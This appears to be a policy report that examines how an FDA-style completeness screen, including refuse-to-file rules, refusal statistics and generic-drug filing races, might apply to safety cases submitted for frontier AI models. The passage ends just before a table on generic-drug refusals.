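# Completeness Review Before Substantive Review for Frontier AI Safety Cases

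## What a completeness review is and what a safety case is

Many regulators review an application in two stages. In the completeness review, officials check whether the application contains what they need to review it. In the substantive review, they fully assess whether the evidence and argument justify approval. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to get through both. It sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory studies, clinical trials and manufacturing data as a new drug application, or NDA. Under *Filing an NDA and receiving an ANDA* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations (an ANDA is the shorter application for a generic drug), the agency has 60 days to make a "threshold determination" that an NDA is complete enough for substantive review. According to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, FDA staff check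 whether the application on its face has all the required information in the correct form, and whether another drug's period of market exclusivity blocks it. If the application passes these checks, the FDA files it without having decided whether the drug works, and a 180-day review period begins.

The decision to file a drug application or refuse to file it comes before substantive review, so neither outcome is a finding about whether the drug is safe or effective.

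The same two gates appear elsewhere in American regulation. Under FDA's *Refuse to Accept Policy for 510(k)s* (2022), staff check that a medical device submission meets a "minimum threshold of acceptability" before they review it. A 510(k) is a notice that a company files before it markets certain devices. The Environmental Protection Agency's pesticide rule *Incomplete applications*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, commits the agency not to "begin or continue" the review of an incomplete application, so staff who notice a gap late can still stop the review.

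### Why regulators screen first

Agencies say they do completeness reviews to save reviewers' time, tell applicants about gaps early, start the review clock fairly, and deter companies from filing unfinished applications to hold a place in line.

The FDA's Center for Veterinary Medicine adopted its screen because of a backlog. Staff had been keeping deficient submissions "active" in the queue while they waited for companies to send more, and FDA's *How the Center for Veterinary Medicine Intends to Handle Deficient Submissions* (2002) lists such submissions among the significant drains on reviewers' time. An informal survey of the center's reviewers, described in FDA's *Final Guidance for Industry and Reviewers* (2002), found incorrect statistical analyses, final reports that did not reflect the actual data, and electronic files that disagreed with the paper originals. The center told staff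 to refuse a submission when the number or type of errors made them doubt the quality of the whole, so the screen is partly a judgment of quality as well as a check for missing material.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio stations, reported that its "hard look" rules had significantly reduced the burden from careless applicants. Under the rules, staff sent back applications that lacked specified information instead of writing to ask for it. Before the rules, staff had to return nearly 40 percent of applications for FM stations. The FCC was assessing its own policy, and most of the evidence for the other purposes also comes from agencies.

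FDA's *Good Review Practice* (2025), the manual for staff who screen drug applications, argues that a company refused by day 60 can begin repairs far sooner than one that learns of the same defects at the end of a full review, and so may reach approval sooner. This is right when the defect would have led to rejection anyway, but if reviewers could have resolved it with a letter, a refusal only delays the application. A quick check also can't warn of every serious problem, because a reviewer who reads closely enough to do that has in effect started the substantive review. In October 2025 the FDA published the checklists that its drug staff use, so that companies can look for gaps before they submit.

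The clock matters because the FDA has deadlines to meet. In the early 1990s it began collecting fees from drug companies and promised in return to finish reviews within a fixed time. Pink Sheet's *Refuse-to-File Turns 25* (2017), a trade publication article, traces the refusal policy to that bargain. An agency that promises a decision by a certain date needs some way to decline an application that is not ready. Otherwise the weeks a company spends supplying missing parts come out of the agency's time. Other applicants lose time as well. When the FDA (1993) announced its guidance on refusals, it said that accepting an application in obvious need of extensive modification was unfair to companies that had submitted complete ones, because it could delay their reviews.

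A review queue and a time clock also give companies a reason to file applications before they are finished. Pink Sheet's *FDA Generics Division Will Crack Down on Incomplete ANDAs* reports that generic drug makers regularly filed incomplete applications "simply to enter the review queue and start the time clock." The FDA's generics division said it could no longer do partial reviews and began refusing such filings. Once the agency refuses them consistently, companies can no longer hold a place in the queue with an incomplete application.

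### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that people can use a system safely enough in a particular setting, called the operational context. For an AI model, the operational context is mainly who can access the model and how. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The developer writes the case, usually before a major decision such as whether to release the system. Someone else then reviews it, and in some industries a single regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

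Buhl and colleagues illustrate the parts of a safety case with a sketch for an imaginary language model. The table follows their sketch, except that it uses "claim" for their "objective" and puts assumptions, which they treat as part of the scope, in a separate row.

| Part | What the developer supplies | In the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The safety outcome that the developer says it has achieved | The chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year |
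| Argument | The reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim | The system could not cause such harm even if it tried, because its abilities stay below a set of "red lines" |
| Evidence | Test results, reports and analyses, with an account of how people produced them | Expert advice on where the red lines belong; test results with the testing script; a report from outside testers who tried to provoke harmful behavior; a forecast of how abilities may grow after release |
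| Scope | The system and the setting that the case covers | A model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account, with an automated monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff |
| Assumptions | Conditions that must hold for the argument to work | Abilities grow no further than a set margin, which allows for a year of better prompting and supporting software and for some additional training |

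The claim in this example depends mostly on the argument. It follows if the experts put the red lines in the right places, the tests would have revealed a model that crossed one, and later improvements stay inside the margin. Without the expert advice, the reviewer has only test scores and no reason to think that a low score means a low risk. This is why Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case is more than a collection of relevant information and different from a checklist of good practices. The developer has to explain why the evidence is enough, and the system is presumed unsafe until the developer has shown otherwise. When improvements to the model exceed the margin, the case lapses and the developer must prepare a new one.

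Buhl and colleagues do not present the sketch as sufficient or sound, even for near-future models. It rests on an "inability argument", which a developer can no longer use once a model is capable enough to do serious damage. The developer would then have to argue that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe, and either argument needs different evidence.

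Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, using Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim sits at the top, narrower claims branch beneath it, and each branch ends in a reference to data or results.

### From British reactors to AI models

Safety cases began in Britain, where they were formally introduced in the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries had traditionally shown that a plant or vehicle was safe by showing that it followed specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, many people lost confidence in that approach, objecting that a company could follow the rules without assessing the safety of its whole system. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show how it meets that goal. Britain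 required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations by regulation in 1992, and the method has since spread to defense, aerospace, healthcare, high-rise buildings and self-driving cars.

Nuclear, petrochemical and rail regulators must approve a safety case before they grant a license to build or operate, according to Buhl and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, though most practitioners think they do. Critics argue that safety cases can give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that becomes a bureaucratic exercise and confirms what the company had already decided.

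The idea reached frontier AI in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues published an early framework, and a paper by Buhl and colleagues followed. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research program, which produced templates for particular arguments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks, which are their company-wide policies for managing risks from their models. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities from 2025, and the International AI Safety Report both took their definitions from the Clymer and Buhl papers. Some writers also linked safety cases to government approval. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that developers might have to submit a structured case that a large training run is acceptably safe, and that regulators might in time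 approve such runs in advance and might also decide whether to authorize a model's release.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases are mostly written after training, to justify releasing a finished model. They point out that an aircraft engine is fit to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights are one step among many. If they are right, a file sent to a regulator with only tests of the finished model lacks a large part of what a safety case should contain, however good the tests are.

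### Why the two fit awkwardly

A completeness review needs a standard to compare the file with. For drugs, federal rules prescribe the content and format of the application, including a completed form, an English translation of any part in another language, and a statement for each clinical study on whether it complied with the rules on informed consent. An official can check whether those items are there without forming an opinion about the drug. Some cases are harder to judge, but they are marginal, and both the regulator and the applicant can read the long list of requirements in advance.

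In a safety case, the developer chooses the argument, and the argument determines which evidence belongs in the file. Suppose one company argues that its model is too weak to help anyone build a biological weapon, and submits tests of what the model can do. Another concedes that its model is strong enough but argues that its safeguards will stop misuse, so its case depends on how those safeguards held up when skilled people attacked them. A regulator who demanded the same documents from both might collect capability tests from the second company that don't support its argument, and never ask for the attack results that it needs. A regulator who could confidently write a list covering every case would have much less need for safety cases, which are used largely where experts have little confidence about which precise measures will reliably reduce the risk. Buhl and colleagues argue that this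 is true of frontier AI.

Omissions are difficult to classify. Suppose a developer's case deals thoroughly with biological weapons but never mentions cyberattacks. One official may call the file incomplete, while another may call it complete but unpersuasive. Choosing between them requires deciding whether this model's developer should have addressed cyberattacks, which is a question about the merits. Feakins and colleagues note that it is still unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should identify.

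Other gaps are visible from the structure alone. The same authors criticize a published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence supports it. A reader can spot that gap without any view about cyber risk. So a completeness review can check some part of a safety case, and the design problem is to find out how large that part is.

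The FDA expects a drug application to be complete when it arrives and does not accept one that a company builds up through later amendments, but a traditional safety case keeps changing for as long as the system is in use. An agency checking safety cases for completeness would therefore have to choose which version to check and say which later changes require a new submission. It would also have to guard against paper safety, since a developer who knows that officials will first look for certain headings has a reason to supply them.

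The United States does not license frontier AI, so this report discusses a possible design. Anyone who proposes a license has to settle whether officials can check a safety case for gaps without judging its merits, and whether that check would strengthen the licensing system or give officials an easy way to block a company for political reasons.

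## Separating missing information from weak evidence: how the FDA files a drug application

The FDA has been refusing incomplete drug applications for more than thirty years, and it has written down how its staff should tell missing information from weak evidence. The legal basis is section 314.101 of the federal drug rules, which appears in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*. Under this section, the FDA "may" refuse to file an application for any of nine reasons, most of which concern missing or unusable material. It "will" refuse to file one if certain legal bars apply, such as another drug's exclusivity. Most of the difficulty comes from one of the nine discretionary reasons, that the application does not "on its face" contain the information that the law and the rules require.

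Staff get their working instructions from the FDA manual on refusals, MAPP 6025.4. The checklists that the agency added in October 2025 fill more than half of the manual's 58 pages. It is for the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which handles most drugs and some biological products but not vaccines.

### The sixty days

For a drug with a new active ingredient, much of the work on completeness happens before the company files. The FDA and the industry negotiate the terms of review every five years, and the current terms are in FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* (PDUFA is the Prescription Drug User Fee Act). Under these terms, the FDA strongly encourages a company to meet with its reviewers, generally at least two months before filing, where they agree on what a complete application will contain. They can also agree that a few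 minor parts may arrive up to 30 days after the rest. For example, a company could send 15 months of shelf-life data to update the 12 months in the original file, but it could not hold back the full report of a large final-stage trial. If the late parts miss the 30-day limit, the FDA can refuse the whole application.

So the FDA and the applicant write part of the list together for each application. A regulator could do the same for safety cases, since no general list can cover them.

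Once the application arrives, a reviewer from each discipline reads the relevant part. The manual has checklists for clinical medicine, animal and laboratory studies, statistics, clinical pharmacology and manufacturing quality, and another for the project manager, who looks at forms and certifications. Reviewers also review the record of what the FDA told the company during the drug's development. They sort the gaps they find into those the company can probably fix within the 60 days and those it can't.

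The fixable gaps are mostly clerical: broken navigation in the electronic file, a missing financial disclosure form, or a small amount of data that the company collected but forgot to send. Another is a badly worded certification that the company employed nobody whom the FDA has barred from the industry. The company may not qualify this certification with "to the best of my knowledge." The reviewer tells a team leader about such gaps at once, and the project manager sends them to the company with a deadline, combining the requests from all disciplines into one if possible. If the answer comes too late, staff don't have to read it, because they can't move the filing decision past its due date.

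Companies do not always get a chance to correct small defects. If a larger defect is going to lead to refusal, staff do not tell the company about the small ones before sending the refusal letter. If there are too many small defects to fix in time, the manual directs staff to refuse the application without offering that chance, so a gap that is harmless alone can contribute to a refusal.

The reviewers then bring their conclusions to a filing meeting, which the project manager schedules by day 30 for a priority review and by day 45 for a standard one. (For most new drugs, the FDA aims to finish a priority review within six months of the filing date and a standard review within ten.) At the meeting, team leaders present any disagreements to the director of the clinical division, who makes the final decision. If staff disagreed about refusing to file the application, the director must inform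 the office above the division.

If the FDA refuses to file an application, it sends the company a letter by day 60. The letter must separate the defects that justify the refusal from any other concerns the staff want to mention. If the FDA files the application, it puts those other concerns in a letter that the company receives by day 74. The FDA calls them "filing review issues," meaning substantive concerns that reviewers noticed early and that may affect approval later. This second letter is useful because a reviewer who spots a weakness on day 20 can record it and warn the company without making it a reason for refusal.

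### Filing issues and review issues

The manual allows staff to refuse an application only over a filing issue, not a review issue. FDA defines filing issues as deficiencies that "on their face" make an application unreviewable, administratively incomplete or inconsistent with regulatory requirements. Review issues are concerns that "require in-depth review and complex judgments," such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, or whether an effect is large enough to matter to patients. FDA acknowledges in the manual that many issues do not fit easily into either category, and that the classification often depends on "the magnitude of the deficiency."

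Missing information is sometimes easy to distinguish from weak evidence. The rules require an integrated summary of safety that combines the safety findings from the company's whole development program. If the summary is missing, the application is incomplete, and an official can establish that without forming an opinion about the drug.

Under the manual, a section that nobody can review is equivalent to one that the company left out. Reviewers are supposed to try opening the datasets in ordinary statistical software during the filing review. They may find that patients have no unique identifier that stays the same across the application, so nobody can reliably match a person's efficacy data to their safety data. Or the file with the main results may lack the treatment codes, so nobody can tell who received the drug. Finding these faults takes some skill, but two competent reviewers should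 agree on whether they exist. Staff have to consult the center's informatics office before refusing to file an application because its electronic files are inaccessible.

Other subjects can fall on either side of the line. The table sets out how the manual and its checklists treat five of them.

| Subject | Grounds for refusal | Left to substantive review |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint (the outcome that a trial measures) | The endpoint is obviously inappropriate or clinically irrelevant, or the FDA had already called it unacceptable | Staff doubt that it is the best measure |
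| Number of pivotal trials (the main trials meant to show that the drug works) | There is one trial, the FDA had said that more were necessary, and the company's justification is inadequate | There is one trial, and the FDA had agreed to accept that or finds the justification good enough for filing |
| Margin in a noninferiority trial (how much worse than an existing drug the new one may be) | The company gives no explanation of its choice | The company explains its choice, and staff doubt that the margin is appropriate |
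| Interactions with other drugs | There is no information at all | There is some information, but it may be too thin |
| Studies in children | The assessment is missing or has a large gap | The assessment is there, and its adequacy is in doubt |

The row on noninferiority trials shows the distinction most clearly. The result of such a trial depends on the margin, because a fairly poor drug would pass if the margin were wide enough. An official can check whether the file explains the company's choice of margin without deciding the medical question of whether that explanation is right. The same test would work on the "red lines" in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched. An official could check whether a developer has explained why it set them where it did, and leave the full review to decide whether they are in the right place.

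The row on drug interactions is cruder. Under the checklist, reviewers should refuse an application "only if there is complete lack of information," so a single weak study is enough to pass that item. This makes the check predictable, but reviewers then have to catch the weak study in the full review. Staff have more discretion over studies in children. A footnote in the manual allows them to treat an inadequate assessment as either kind of issue, "depending upon the scope of the inadequacy," and gives no number or test for scope.

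### What the agency said earlier

The manual applies a different rule, the prior-communication rule, to disputes about how a company ran its trials. A dispute over a trial's design, endpoint or statistical plan is a review issue unless the FDA had already told the company that its choice was unacceptable. In that case, staff may treat the dispute as a filing issue.

Suppose a company tests a kidney drug by measuring protein in patients' urine, and some reviewers think it should have counted cases of kidney failure. If the question never came up before the company applied, the FDA should file the application and let the full review settle it. But suppose officials met with the company after its mid-stage trials and told it that the urine measure would not be acceptable, and the company went ahead anyway. The FDA may then refuse to file, even though the science and the application are the same.

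The rule replaces a hard scientific question with an easier one about the record, which staff can usually answer from meeting minutes within 60 days. It is fair to the company, which received a warning before spending years on the trial. It also gives companies a reason to take the agency's advice seriously while they can still change a trial's design.

But the rule only moves the merits judgment to an earlier date. Someone at the FDA had already decided that the urine measure was unacceptable, perhaps in a meeting with less evidence than the application now contains. If that advice was wrong, the rule lets the error block a full review. Published guidance on a disease also counts as prior communication, so a general document that staff wrote without a company's product in mind can block a full review too. The company and the agency can also disagree about what the agency said, as Moderna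 and the FDA's vaccine center did in 2026 over a flu vaccine.

This rule for sorting disputes works only where an agency has been advising applicants for years before they file. A new AI licensing body would have no record of advice to its first applicants, so it would have to create one, through early meetings with minutes or published guidance, before it could use the rule.

### Where staff judge the merits anyway

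The definitions are hardest to apply when a company leaves something out and explains why. A drug that people will take for years normally needs long-term animal studies to see whether it causes cancer. A company might omit them and argue that existing evidence already answers the question. Under the manual, staff should consider "the merits of such explanations," and the presence of one is not enough to justify accepting an incomplete application. This goes beyond a strict reading of "on its face," under which the official would note that an explanation exists and pass the file along.

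If any explanation were enough, a company could pass the check by writing one sentence for each missing study. But to judge whether an explanation for missing animal studies is adequate, the reviewer has to decide whether the existing evidence makes those studies unnecessary. That is a toxicologist's judgment, of the kind the manual elsewhere reserves for the full review. The manual uses "without adequate explanation," or similar wording, in several examples of serious deficiencies, including a missing statistical analysis, trials that failed to reach statistical significance, and a company's failure to study the drug in all the groups of patients who would use it.

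This matters more for safety cases than for drug applications. A drug application consists mainly of required studies, and explanations for omissions are a small part of it, whereas a safety case consists largely of explanation. An official told to weigh the merits of every explanation in a safety case would soon be doing the substantive review.

The FDA acknowledged this overlap in *Refuse to File* (2017), its guidance for companies, which was still a draft when the agency revised the manual. The guidance says that "some review issues may render an application incomplete" and so lead to refusal. It describes such refusals as untypical but gives no test for identifying which review issues make an application incomplete. Taken literally, it contradicts the manual's instruction that staff should refuse applications only over filing issues.

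The checklists vary in how well they separate missing information from weak evidence. The statistics checklist separates comments on trial design from possible grounds for refusal, which cover whether reports are available and whether data files are accessible and free of meaningful errors. The clinical pharmacology checklist also separates "criteria for refusal to file" from a preliminary assessment of quality. The clinical checklist mixes the two in a single list of 41 items. Reviewers check whether certain documents are present, but also whether the pivotal trials "appear to be adequate and well-controlled" and whether the company has "adequately evaluated" the safety problems known from similar drugs. The word "appear" suggests a quick look, but reviewers are still judging the strength of the evidence.

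Even an item that looks like counting can require judgment. For drugs that patients take long term, the clinical checklist refers to international guidelines that recommend safety data from 1,500 patients overall, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. Patients count toward these totals only if they took a dose "believed to be efficacious," so the reviewer has to judge which doses work before counting the patients.

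A checklist like this also depends on the standard for approval, which can change. When the FDA revised the manual in October 2025, a company with a single pivotal trial had to justify not having a second, and the clinical checklist still has spaces for two. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then the head of its biologics center, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the agency's default. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*, this changed policy, not law, because the statute has permitted approval on that basis since 1997. The trade publication BioPharma Dive reported that the FDA may still sometimes ask for two trials. The FDA followed with draft guidance in June, which may put the burden on the agency to justify demanding a second trial, according to the law firm Arnold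 & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

An application with one good trial could thus look incomplete in 2025 and complete in 2026, even though Congress had not changed the law. Staff will presumably start checking for the confirmatory evidence, which might come from related trials or other drugs in the same class. AI evaluation methods change faster than drug trials do, so an AI regulator would face this problem more often.

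The FDA separates missing information from weak evidence well where a rule names an item and staff check only whether it is there in usable form. It does so less well where the manual uses the word "adequate," and there applicants depend on the surrounding procedure for protection. The checklists offer little protection. When the FDA published them, it cautioned that they were "not necessarily comprehensive," so a company can satisfy every item and still receive a refusal. Applicants are protected more by the requirement that a named official decide by a fixed date and give written reasons, and by their ability to insist on a full review if they disagree.

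### After a refusal

Companies often ask the FDA to approve one drug for several indications, meaning the diseases or conditions it would treat. If the application is complete for one indication but has a serious gap for another, the FDA can file the first part and refuse the second. An AI regulator could do the same when a developer seeks permission for several uses of a model, provided the evidence for each use can stand alone.

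A company whose application is refused can correct it and submit it again. If the company disagrees with the refusal, it has 30 days to ask the FDA for an informal conference. After the conference, it can tell the agency to file the application over protest, with or without corrections, and under the rule in eCFR the agency "will" do so. This right doesn't cover refusals based on a legal bar such as exclusivity. Generic drug makers don't have it either. Under the same rule, they can withdraw the application, correct and resubmit it, or let it lapse.

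The filing date for a protested application is 60 days after the company asked for the conference. If the refusal letter arrives on day 60 and the company asks for the conference that day, the FDA files the application on day 120. If the company takes the full 30 days it is allowed, the FDA files on day 150. A mistaken refusal therefore usually delays filing by two to three months for a company that protests, though an unpaid fee can delay it longer.

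The FDA has made protest unattractive in other ways, at least for drugs with new active ingredients and new biological products. Under the FDA commitment letter, the agency still aims to finish the review within the usual six or ten months, but the company loses the midpoint update and the meeting near the end of the review. Staff generally will not read anything the company adds or ask it for information. If the FDA declines to approve the drug and the company resubmits, the agency reviews the new version "as available resources permit," instead of aiming to finish in two or six months, as it does for other resubmissions.

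Under the rules in the eCFR, the FDA can also deny approval because the company has not corrected a deficiency listed in the refusal letter. Filing over protest therefore makes sense for a company that believes its application is already complete, but a company that knows something is missing has very little reason to do it.

These terms may outlast the current agreement, which runs out in September 2027. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that in August the FDA published a proposed successor for fiscal years 2028 through 2032. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, says in *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026) that the proposal keeps the existing processes and timelines for reviewing applications. Congress still has to pass a law to renew the fees.

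The fees add a modest penalty for a refused application. For fiscal year 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit an application that needs clinical data, and half as much for one that does not. The fee is due on submission, and under the U.S. Code's *Authority to assess and use drug fees*, the FDA must treat an application as incomplete until the company has paid. If the FDA refuses to file the application, it returns 75 percent of the fee, keeping about $1.15 million when clinical data are needed. The company then owes the full fee again, whether it resubmits or files over protest, which brings its total to about $5.75 million at 2027 rates.

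If an application passes the filing check but fails the full review, the company does not pay a second application fee to resubmit the same product. The extra charge therefore falls on companies that file incomplete applications, not on those that file complete but unconvincing ones, even though the second group uses far more of the reviewers' time. This is a sensible incentive if the aim is to stop companies from filing early to hold a place in line. But it doesn't affect some applicants, because drugs for rare diseases are generally exempt from the fee, and the FDA waives it for the first application from a company with fewer than 500 employees and no approved drug on the market.

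## How often drug applications are refused and how applicants respond

Few companies have to choose between correcting an application and protesting, because the FDA files nearly all the new drug applications it receives. The fullest count is in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021), by Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, who worked at the agency and could read letters that outsiders cannot. It covers 2,475 applications that companies sent to the FDA's drug center from 2008 through 2017. Just under half were new drug applications, and the others were efficacy supplements, in which a company asks to sell an approved drug for a new use or to a new group of patients.

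The FDA refused to file 98 of the applications, or 4.0 percent. It refused 73 of the 1,180 new drug applications (6.2 percent) and 25 of the 1,295 supplements (1.9 percent). It refused five applications twice, so the study covered 103 refusal letters. The count leaves out original applications for biological products, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the years since 2017.

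A low refusal rate does not show that the screen is accurate. It could mean that companies file complete applications, or that staff let unreviewable ones through. Later approval figures support the first explanation, because they suggest that reviewers could evaluate most of the applications they received. Of the applications filed in fiscal year 2024, the agency approved 76 percent of priority ones and 68 percent of standard ones in the first round of review, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress, Prescription Drug User Fee Act, FY 2025*. These figures are preliminary, and they include biological products, so they don't match the earlier study's sample exactly.

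### What the letters complain about

Chahal and colleagues found 644 separate reasons for refusal in the 103 letters, typically four per letter. Of these, 544 (84.5 percent) concerned scientific or technical matters, and the other 100 concerned legal requirements or the organization of the file. Chemistry and manufacturing accounted for 125 reasons, safety for 102 and efficacy for 94. Almost 45 percent of the letters cited a problem with the efficacy evidence, and 26 percent cited problems with both efficacy and safety.

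The 84.5 percent figure does not prove that staff judge the science at the filing stage, because the paper sorts the reasons for refusal mainly by subject. A missing safety study and one that staff thought too weak would both count as scientific. The paper describes the gaps as primarily missing information, which is the basis for refusal that the FDA's manual calls for, but its main categories do not separate missing evidence from weak evidence. It therefore can't settle how often staff refused an application over an issue that belonged in substantive review. It does show that the screen is technical work. If safety cases fail in similar ways, an AI regulator would need technical staff for its completeness review.

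In 27 of the 103 letters, the FDA remarked that the company had not followed advice it received before filing. The advice most often concerned the design of clinical trials (nine letters) or chemistry and manufacturing (seven). The study classed these remarks as comments, separate from the grounds for refusal, so the figure does not show how often ignoring advice caused a refusal. It also did not count companies that ignored advice and had their applications accepted for review anyway. Still, at least a quarter of the refusals went to companies that had some warning and could have fixed the problems more easily before filing than after.

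### What happens to refused applications

By July 2019 companies had resubmitted 53 of the 98 applications. The median resubmission took 182 days, though 16 took more than a year. The FDA had approved 38 of the 53, a median of 784 days after the original submission. That period includes the time spent fixing the applications and going through any further rejections. Companies had withdrawn four of the resubmitted applications, and the FDA had refused three again.

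Companies never resubmitted most of the other applications. They withdrew six, and 37 were still in refused status, half of them for more than six years. (The study's groups overlap slightly and add up to 100.) So about four in ten refused applications were effectively abandoned. Chahal and colleagues did not report why companies gave up, and their figures fit at least two explanations. The companies may have concluded that their drugs did not work, in which case the refusals spared reviewers dozens of pointless reviews. Or some may have had a useful drug but could not pay for the missing study.

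The delay is also hard to interpret. Chahal and colleagues compared the resubmitted applications with all the drugs and biological products that the FDA reviewed in 2018, and found that the resubmitted ones took about 16 to 18 months longer to win approval. Refusal can't explain the whole gap, because the refused applications were worse to begin with and many would have taken longer anyway. Isolating the effect of refusal would require a comparison group of similar applications that the FDA did file, matched on factors such as review priority. Chahal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have one.

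A rough calculation shows why the comparison group matters. Suppose a drug with a new active ingredient is due for a standard review, which ends about 12 months after submission. The FDA refuses the application at month 2, the company takes the median six months to repair it and resubmits at month 8, and the review ends at month 20.

If the FDA had instead filed the flawed application and turned it down at month 12, the company would have spent the same six months on repairs and waited six more for a second review. It would have had its answer at month 24, so the refusal saved four months. But if reviewers could have resolved the flaws with a letter during the first review, the company would have had its answer at month 12, and the refusal delayed that answer by eight months. Whether refusals speed up or slow down approval overall depends on how many applications fall into each group, which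 nobody has measured.

Only four companies in the study filed over protest, and the FDA approved none of their drugs after full review. Chahal and colleagues conclude that protesting may not be worthwhile. That is probably good advice, but four cases are weak evidence. If each application had an even chance of approval, all four would fail one time in 16. It is also unfair to compare them with the 53 resubmissions, 38 of which were approved, because the companies that resubmitted had a chance to fix their applications first.

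The unattractive terms of protest also make failure more likely, and the agency that refused the application also decides whether to approve the drug. The four applications could have failed because the refusals were right or because nobody took a fresh look at them. An AI regulator that wants protests to catch mistaken refusals should have different officials handle the protested cases. The median wait between the refusal letter and filing over protest was about five and a half months, compared with the two or three months that the current timetable implies.

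### Most refusals stay secret

Outsiders could not have done this study, because the law generally bars the FDA from disclosing that it has refused an application for an unapproved drug. The public depends on companies to disclose refusals, and they disclosed only 16 of the 103 letters. They did so within a median of five days, but none released a full letter. Eleven mentioned at least one of the FDA's reasons, and together companies disclosed 35 of the 644 reasons, even counting vague or partial mentions. By contrast, an earlier study that Chahal and colleagues cite found that companies announced 88 percent of their new drug submissions.

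Companies seem to disclose refusals mainly because of investors. Companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 refusal letters. Private companies disclosed one of 35, and that company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Foreign companies without American shares disclosed one of 26, though filings with foreign regulators were not searched.

The FDA sometimes releases a refusal letter, with parts blacked out, after it approves the drug. It had done so for 29 of the 38 approved applications, a median of 34 months after the refusal. This delay makes the letters less useful to later applicants. The releases also leave out every drug that was never approved, and so omit the cases where a refusal may have kept a good drug off the market. Counting disclosures by both companies and the FDA, 66 of the 103 letters were still secret in July 2019.

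This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether agency staff treat similar applications alike. It also means that the refusals debated in public are a small and unrepresentative sample. In 2010, an FDA transparency report recommended that the agency disclose refusals and their contents when it issues them, which might require new regulations. The FDA had not adopted the recommendation when Chahal and colleagues wrote. The agency had also been publishing complete response letters, in which it rejects applications after full review, but appeared to have paused by November 2026, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). An AI licensing statute could require publication from the start, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.

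### Generic drugs and the race to file first

The FDA publishes monthly totals for its refusals of generic drug applications. A generic company does not have to repeat the brand-name drug's clinical trials. It mainly has to show that its product has the same active ingredient and delivers the same amount of it to the body. Before reviewing that evidence, the FDA decides whether the application is "substantially complete," which *ANDA Submissions* (2016) defines as being, on its face, "sufficiently complete to permit a substantive review." If it is not, the FDA refuses to receive the application.

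A lot of money can depend on whether an application is substantially complete. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company can seek approval for a generic before the brand-name drug's patents expire by asserting that the patents are invalid or that its product does not infringe them. The first company to submit a substantially complete application with such a challenge can earn 180 days of exclusivity, during which the FDA may not approve later challengers. During that time, its main competition is the brand-name company. Companies that file on the same first day share the exclusivity. If the brand-name drug has a new active ingredient, the law generally lets challengers file starting four years after its approval, so several may file on that day.

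The reward gives companies a strong reason to file early, and the completeness requirement stops them from filing an application with little in it. Suppose company A applies in March with data from too few test batches, and company B submits a complete application in April. If the FDA refuses A's application, the corrected version counts as a new submission with a new date, and B becomes the first filer. If staff let the gap pass, A remains the first filer. The two products may be equally good, but how an official classifies a gap in the data determines which company gets six months of sales with little competition.

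The FDA limits this discretion with a rule cruder than anything in its manual for new drugs. Staff classify each defect as major or minor, and the FDA refuses any application with at least one major defect or at least ten minor ones. If an application has only minor defects, and fewer than ten, the company gets seven calendar days to fix them, and the FDA refuses the application if the company misses the deadline. After a refusal, the company must pay a new fee to reapply. Under the 2013 draft of these standards, it also lost a quarter of the first fee, according to Lachman Consultants, a firm that advises generic drug makers.

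The cutoff of ten defects for treating an application as unreviewable is arbitrary, but it is easy to apply and applicants can see it in advance. Much still depends on which defects count as major, and most of the guidance deals with that.

An AI licensing law could avoid the worst of the race by giving no legal reward for filing first. Developers would still compete over release dates, so a wrongful refusal would delay them and perhaps lose them customers, but it would not also give a rival a period of exclusivity.

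### The fall in generic refusals

The FDA often refused generic drug applications even before the industry began paying review fees in fiscal year 2013, which started in October 2012. It refused 497 applications from 2009 through 2012, according to GaBI Online's *FDA publishes guidance on ANDAs for new strengths*, and the yearly rate ranged from 9.4 to 18 percent. When the fees began, the agency promised to develop "enhanced" refusal standards.

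The table shows what followed. Most figures for 2015 and 2017 come from the FDA's *Activities Report of the Generic Drugs Program (FY 2015)* and *Activities Report of the Generic Drug Program (FY 2017)*. Lachman Consultants compiled most of the others from the agency's reports, and the 2016 figure for complete response letters comes from *FDA Revises Refuse-to-Receive Guidance for ANDAs* (Brennan, 2016). The last column counts controlled correspondence, the FDA's term for companies' written questions about its requirements.

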